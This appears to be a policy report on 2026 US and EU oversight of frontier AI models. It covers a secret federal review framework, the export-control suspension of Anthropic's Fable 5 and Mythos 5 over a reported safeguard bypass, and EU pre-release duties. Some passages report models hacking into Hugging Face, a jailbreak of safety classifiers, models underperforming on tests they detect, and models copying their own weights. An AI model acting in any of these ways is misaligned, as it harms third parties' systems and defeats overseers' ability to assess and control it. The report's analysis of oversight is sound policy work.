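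Section 3 of the order deals with frontier models. Clause (a) sets up the classified cyber benchmark and requires the director of the NSA to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding which models are covered. Because the benchmark is secret, developers cannot train a model on its questions. But researchers outside the government cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, and a developer may not know whether a new model will meet it.

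Clause (b) partly solves the developer's problem by requiring the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. If the model does, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.

Under the order, the government's access period of up to 30 days comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. News reports have often described it as 30 days before public release. The partners might be software companies or banks that get the model early to repair their systems. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to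 the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. It could begin later, because 30 days is a maximum. The order does not require a company to wait if the testers have not finished.

The order doesn't say what happens if a developer has no partner stage and releases a model straight to the public. The 30 days would then have no obvious end date.

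Clause (b) also lets the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had picked the organisations for Mythos, but under the order officials could argue for adding a water company or a community bank. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. It neither includes nor excludes foreign organisations, so a European bank's access would depend on negotiation.

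Clause (c) says that Section 3 cannot be read as a licensing power, but this gave developers only limited reassurance, because later in June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Another provision says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose model leaked from a government computer could sue only under a contract or another law.

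### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the framework. Before the deadline, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or when companies would begin using it.

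Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies in the room have had to rely largely on memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, based on people briefed on the meetings, gives the main provisions:

- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
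- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and only some employees have access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are out.

Officials reportedly also asked companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This avoids the trouble the o1 testers had with an unfinished model, but a late review cannot catch harm that happens during development. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents. In early August, Meta became the third large developer to report one, as Nolan noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Yet the final framework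 has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

The exemption for open models is hard to reconcile with the case for early review, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that administration officials told companies on 4 August they might extend the framework to open models. The extended framework would still not cover Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

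No public list of participants exists. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those at the 4 August meeting, along with some smaller companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Google as a participant. Neither mentions xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to submit its next model.

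Some developers cooperated before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

The secrecy drew criticism and left small companies that had not seen the rules unable to plan releases around them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

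A White House official replied that "just because things are unclassified" does not mean the government will broadcast them. The government has good reasons to hide the benchmark questions and the details of how it stores models, but those reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model or the way to request a review. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

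### CAISI after the order

The order gave the central decisions to the NSA and other security agencies. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI resume publishing, arguing that this would help America stay competitive (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The pause also matters to European officials, who cannot see CAISI's classified work but had been able to read its public reports.

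CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days in April 2026, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. No statute establishes CAISI permanently, so a future Commerce Secretary could reorganise it again.

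In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings inconvenient for the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but other governments would find CAISI's results less useful if they suspected political editing.

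### The state laws

California and New York have made some duties binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

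New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The state laws and the federal scheme cover different parts of the problem. California can penalise a company that breaks its own published safety framework, which CAISI cannot do. But California's officials do not test models, so they depend on what developers disclose. Federal testers can examine a model with its safeguards removed, but only if the company agrees, and they may keep the results secret. Californians can read how a company says it assesses the risk of biological weapons, but they cannot know whether CAISI found the assessment sound.

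According to Axios, even the reporting duties in the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. California's definition of a critical incident largely depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a model breaking into another company's computers would not necessarily trigger a report.

The state laws may not last either. The president has tried to override some of them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill that appeared around the time of the June order would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws and create a federal framework. Another proposal in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

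### Quick cooperation without obligation

The main advantage of the voluntary approach is speed. CAISI had agreements with five major developers four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, whereas a law would have needed months of debate in Congress and would probably have been challenged in court. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot fine them. A developer that fears a penalty has a reason to share only what the law requires, especially when testers want something as sensitive as an unreleased model without safeguards.

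Any company can decline the review, and the one with the most worrying model may have the strongest reason to do so. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, welcomed the June order but said the government must be able to block the release of models that pose an unacceptable national security risk (CGTN, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) asks for evidence that others can verify instead of faith in institutions.

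Companies have reasons to cooperate that are not in the order. They want government contracts and good relations with the White House, and after June they knew that officials could use export controls against them. That pressure probably makes refusal rare among the largest American developers. It is also unpredictable, because it depends on which companies officials favour, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how quickly that can change. A law with a stated threshold and a right of appeal would take longer to write but would be easier for developers to plan around.

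The executive order's focus on hacking is a separate limitation. CAISI examines biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, so the federal effort is wider than the order. But the order's main remedy, early access for trusted partners, works because software companies can repair a flaw in days or weeks, whereas a hospital cannot prepare for a new pathogen in 30 days. If testers found that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, the useful responses would be stronger safeguards or a delayed release, and the order leaves both to the developer.

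## The American suspension of two models in June 2026 and the talks on European access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose section on frontier models created no power to license them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department claimed such a power under export-control law and applied it to two models Anthropic had already released. Anthropic then switched off both models for all users. European officials, who had spent the spring negotiating with Anthropic for access to its Mythos models, now had to deal with the US government as well.

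### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access.

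Fable 5's protection against misuse for hacking relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A bypass, or "jailbreak", is therefore minor if it only gets through a request that the classifiers would have blocked out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

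Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal bypass, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company thought someone probably would eventually.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly found some kind of bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24-hour scramble that followed. It ended at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide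 either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended everyone's access to both models, leaving its older models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

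It is hard to restrict an online service by nationality, because people usually sign up with an email address and can hide which country they are in with a cheap VPN. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, also points out that the directive did not stop an American from using the model and forwarding its answers to a foreigner. The directive therefore interrupted service for many ordinary customers, but a foreign agency with one American helper could have got around it.

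### Two accounts of the bypass

Lutnick's letter did not explain the government's concerns in detail. The fullest account came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose version *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that it could make a cyber weapon operable. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In this account, the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

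Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company thought that recalling models for this reason would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

After two weeks of work with officials and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this code, which may be what Sacks had in mind. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

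If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But the results come from the company with the most to lose, and outsiders had no neutral assessment to compare them with, because administration officials told CAISI in the same month to pause its public reports. The government has published no evidence for the more alarming version.

Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. The Pentagon was still fighting the company in court over the supply-chain designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. That would be hard to explain if those skills were the only danger, though officials could answer that nobody had shown them how to bypass the other models' safeguards.

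Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

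### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is less clear why the model had to be off for 18 days.

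Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give chosen agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It presented these commitments as an extension of its existing work, not as conditions for lifting the controls. The promised access is only for American agencies.

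The most useful idea to come out of the dispute may be a common scale for bypasses. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting one that would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

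By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first of these. Sacks would presumably have scored it higher, so a scale would not have settled who was right. But it would have given the two sides specific points to test, and a European agency could have run the same checks.

### Whether using a model is an export

American export rules cover technology and software as well as physical goods. Sending or taking a controlled item out of the country is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". It counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

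If a company in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a French engineer on a US work visa, it has legally exported them to France, even if the files never leave the building. This would not be an export if she were a permanent resident of the United States, because she would not count as a foreign person.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, confidentially and without the usual public rulemaking, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds an odd mismatch between the letter and one of the provisions it cited. That provision concerns military-intelligence uses by a listed group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter restricted foreigners of every nationality and did not say which military-intelligence use the models served. The letter also relied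 on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

A user in Lyon who types a question into a model running in Virginia receives an answer, but she never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The government could try to control the weights, the answers, or use of the model itself.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users but would restrict the company's foreign employees, possibly including some who are needed to repair the safeguards.

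The models' answers could also count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop something the rules already control, such as software for cyber attacks. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and most people use the models for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. It supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and whether they could was in dispute.

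Existing rules give the least support to controlling use itself. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the rules to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which suggests that the rules do not already cover such use.

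The department's best reply is that a rival who can query a model often enough can train a partial copy of it, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The comparison is good, but it may not hold if distilling a model turns out to be much easier than reconstructing a program.

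Some export lawyers have more sympathy for the government. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that an official who fears a leak should stop it first and argue about the technical merits later. This approach is reasonable for a suspension of a few days with a hearing to follow, but the June letter set no date for a review, at least according to published accounts.

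An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product on the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the directive exceeded the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, and asked the judge to cancel it. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with nothing to cancel, and there is no public sign of a ruling.

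Members of Congress had also written to the Commerce Department on 18 June about the controls, in a letter that Rasser cites and that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, posted on his website. Anthropic's account of the following twelve days does not suggest that this letter affected the outcome. The legal question is therefore still open, and a future Commerce Secretary could impose similar controls on another developer by letter. The company would have to obey on the day the letter arrived, long before a court could decide whether it was lawful.

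### The summit at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were suspended. Euronews wrote in *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) that the cut-off had confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch".

At the opening dinner, several delegations raised a possible exemption from the ban with American representatives, mainly Lutnick. It would cover a limited number of "trusted partners" outside the United States, three diplomats told Reuters in The Straits Times article *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. These were not the same as the "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409.

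The diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington exempted countries, a hospital in Hamburg would keep its access because it was German. If it exempted individual companies, it could accept a French bank and refuse the French AI developer Mistral, and every European applicant would have a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to StratNews Global.

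The final text of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains nothing about access to AI models. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders give work to finance ministers and central banks, ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. They also tell countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy, food and fertiliser. The leaders adopted nine texts at Evian, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, and none was about access to AI models.

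French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, told the Americans that nobody would buy their AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. He argued that this gave Washington its own commercial reason to make Mythos more widely available. Japan Today reported that he expected progress within weeks. His argument is stronger for a bank choosing a supplier for the next ten years than for one that needs the best model now.

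In his closing *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron announced a broader plan for a number of democracies to build a platform over the coming months, where they would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security risks. Ministers would meet in September to finish the work. He said the leaders had agreed to this, but they had not put it in writing, and DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported that they did not agree on a joint declaration.

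On the summit's first day, von der Leyen proposed that the G7 countries exchange information and "ensure cooperation of independent entities that are evaluating models before their market ..." (European Commission, *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa*, 2026). She said that checking products before they enter service was nothing new, since Europeans already do it with aeroplanes and medical devices.

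She returned to this two days later at a lunch with the leaders and the heads of AI companies, including Amodei. In remarks carried by CNA, she said the EU and the US "use each other's trusted technology" and would both gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. "We test planes before flying them", she said, adding that the two sides could lead in AI as they do in aviation safety. She praised the American moves to make companies act responsibly, one of which had cut off Europe's access five days earlier. According to the Greek outlet To Manifesto, she also described the voluntary American checks and the EU's legal ones as two routes to similar goals.

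The aviation comparison overstates what EU law requires, since an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers but the AI Act requires no such approval for a model. Von der Leyen also asked for evaluators to cooperate, but did not say whether one side would accept the other's findings. Her proposal alone would not have helped in June, when the US government and a British institute had already tested Fable 5's safeguards.

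There is no public sign that the trusted-partners scheme was ever set up. It was meant as an exemption from the ban, which was no longer in force two weeks after the summit. The US government and the developers continued to decide case by case who could have the most powerful models.

### What Europeans asked for and received

The European Commission began asking for access to Mythos soon after Anthropic announced the first version in April. The Commission and the company held four or five meetings, but the talks stalled, according to The Next Web. Members of the European Parliament invited Anthropic to discuss the model's risks with them and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the company declined, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI meanwhile gave the Commission access to a new model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's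 enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Commission officials flew to San Francisco for a meeting on 29 May, which led to an offer from Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, making it the first EU body with access to the Mythos model. The Europeans had to arrange a secure way of using the model, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about a framework for this. Neither side disclosed the sticking points, but The Next Web thought they probably included where the data would go, which findings ENISA could pass to member states, and which systems it could test.

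Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that, after the June directive, the EU lost its access within days and would presumably regain it once the controls ended. But the EU lost only an offer of access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access. The talks continued during the suspension, and Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reported that ENISA officials would join a meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 June.

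The end of the controls helped ordinary European users of Fable 5 but did much less for ENISA. Techzine reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the US government discussed which foreign partners could have access to it.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. Regnier confirmed on the 10th that the agency was testing the model and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). He did not mention the AI Office's new powers. The agency may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

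ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster than to Mythos. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a warning about its hacking abilities, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Both companies are American and deal with the same White House, so the US government cannot have caused all of the five-month wait for Mythos. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had released Mythos only to selected organisations and had to negotiate during an export ban.

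European banks had less success in getting access to Mythos. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reported that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in some 15 countries to Glasswing on 2 June. Two weeks later, Reuters found that no European bank had Mythos. At a meeting that spring, officials had encouraged the EU's banks to spend much more on cyber defence. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, had by then begun developing an alternative with Mistral. There is no public sign that any bank in the EU received Mythos later in the year.

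Britain, which is outside the EU, had much better access at first, and its AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. But Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 either, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Later in September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and an American official described it as standing policy for every new frontier model.

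The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. This is the usual reasoning for giving defenders a head start, except that here the British are among those who have to wait. The wait need not be long. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The request embarrassed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The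 report concerned only Britain and contained no similar assurance for ENISA.

### A joint process, or a reason not to rely on one

Rasser thinks the June episode shows what happens when there is no trusted procedure for checking claims about a model. A company's chief executive passed its unconfirmed findings to a cabinet member, and a day later two models were suspended worldwide. He wants Congress to create a security review agency, require it to use its emergency powers in proportion to the danger, and establish a path towards mutual recognition with allies.

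The agency's technical staff could have examined the Amazon report before any minister acted on it. If they found a real problem, they could have given Anthropic a deadline to fix the classifier or restricted the hacking-related functions, without changing everyone else's access. A European office that recognised the agency's methods could have checked the same evidence and told European users whether to worry.

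The other reading is that no amount of shared testing would have kept the models available. Britain is the best evidence. Its institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards and had worked closely with American officials for years, but British users still lost both models in June, along with everyone else. Three months later, the White House asked developers to make the institute itself wait. Given Britain's experience, the EU has little reason to think that a technical agreement with CAISI, which does not control exports, would protect its access.

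This second reading fits the events better, but it can be overstated. Washington withdrew the June controls and the September request, each within about three weeks, apparently because they caused problems for it too. The controls were in force for only 18 of the 102 days between Anthropic's offer at the end of May and the day ENISA's access became public. The restrictions on foreign partners lasted longer, but some of the delay came from an ordinary negotiation over security and scope, which a standing agreement could have settled in advance.

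A joint process could make European access faster without making it secure. To make it more secure, the Commerce Department and the White House would have to promise some notice, or a hearing, before cutting off an ally. The trusted-partners scheme was the only proposal at Evian that came close to requiring such a commitment.

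## What the EU requires before release, and its enforcement since August 2026

ENISA had to wait until September for Mythos 5 because it needed Anthropic's agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and examine their models without their agreement, and to fine those that refuse. The duties it enforces took effect a year earlier and apply to any company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

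The AI Act states the main duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines. Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the code, and the chairs for its safety and security chapter included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. That chapter gives companies and the AI Office the same checklist, and according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it goes far beyond what the industry was already doing.

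### From notification to the decision to release

A developer first has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. If the Commission designated a model itself, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons, according to the European Commission's edition of Article 52.

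The company then adopts a safety framework, which sets out how it will judge and reduce the risks of its models. Under the Code of Practice, the company must finalize the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it.

The framework divides each major risk into measurable tiers. In an invented example for hacking, a model in the lowest tier could explain a known software flaw to a beginner, one in the next tier could write a working attack on that flaw, and one in the top tier could break into a well-defended network without human help. The company describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when its models will go beyond the highest tier they have reached.

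Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. It must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, such as those to privacy or democratic processes.

Light automated tests are enough during much of development, but the company must complete a full assessment before release. Its testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also guard against the model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Where appropriate, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

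The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before continuing development or releasing the model. The weak point is that the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can object that they are too lax, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen.

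### Outside evaluators

The Code also requires evaluations by outsiders who are free of the company's control and do not depend on it financially. This definition leaves some doubt about whether an evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer would qualify.

A company does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its new model is at least about as safe as an older one. The older model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed the full process, and the new model must not score noticeably higher on any relevant benchmark. This exception could often cover a smaller, cheaper version of a developer's existing model, which seems reasonable.

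The other exception applies when the company looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. It must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is easier to abuse, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks and a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard for one.

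After release, signatories must still give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

### The Model Report

The company sets out all of this for the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must justify the decision to release the model, give the results of every relevant evaluation and explain how the company ran the tests. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These samples can help officials spot a misleading score. An official may notice, for example, that a model failed a hacking test only because a tool crashed.

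Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, but need not send it earlier. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. For a model released on 1 October 2026, the framework would have had to be final by 17 September, but the full report could have arrived as late as 22 October.

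The developer therefore carries out most of the EU's pre-release review, and the supervisor may not see the evidence until release day. American officials, by contrast, can test a model before release if the company agrees.

American developers may also have to leave information out of their reports to the AI Office. The Code allows redactions only where a national security law that binds the company requires them. If the NSA told a developer how its model had performed on the classified cyber benchmark, the developer probably could not pass the result on. The AI Office might then read a report on hacking risk that omitted the US government's finding.

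For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is due in less than a month. If the company upgrades a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, it must finish a new assessment before the upgrade goes on sale. The company has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

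### Theft and serious incidents

To protect a model's weights from theft, signatories must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and check the backgrounds of staff who can access them. At a minimum, they must plan for attackers with roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and good existing equipment. A foreign intelligence service could have far greater resources, and the Code lets each company decide whether to expect an attack from one.

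The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company. The security duties do not apply to a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download.

When something goes wrong, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

| Result of the incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
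| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Suspicion is enough to require a report if it is reasonably likely to be right. The company must then report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies slightly more willing to report.

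### Which American companies signed

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, though Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. The company said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Because it did not sign the rest of the Code, it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on copyright and documentation.

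Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. The Code's wording does go further, since the Act contains nothing as specific as five random samples or a 20-day search for evaluators. But a company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's vaguer duties, and has to guess what will satisfy the AI Office.

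Signing the Code has practical advantages. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account commitments the company made under a code of practice. The Commission also warned in its 2025 guidelines that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they work.

### The powers in force since August

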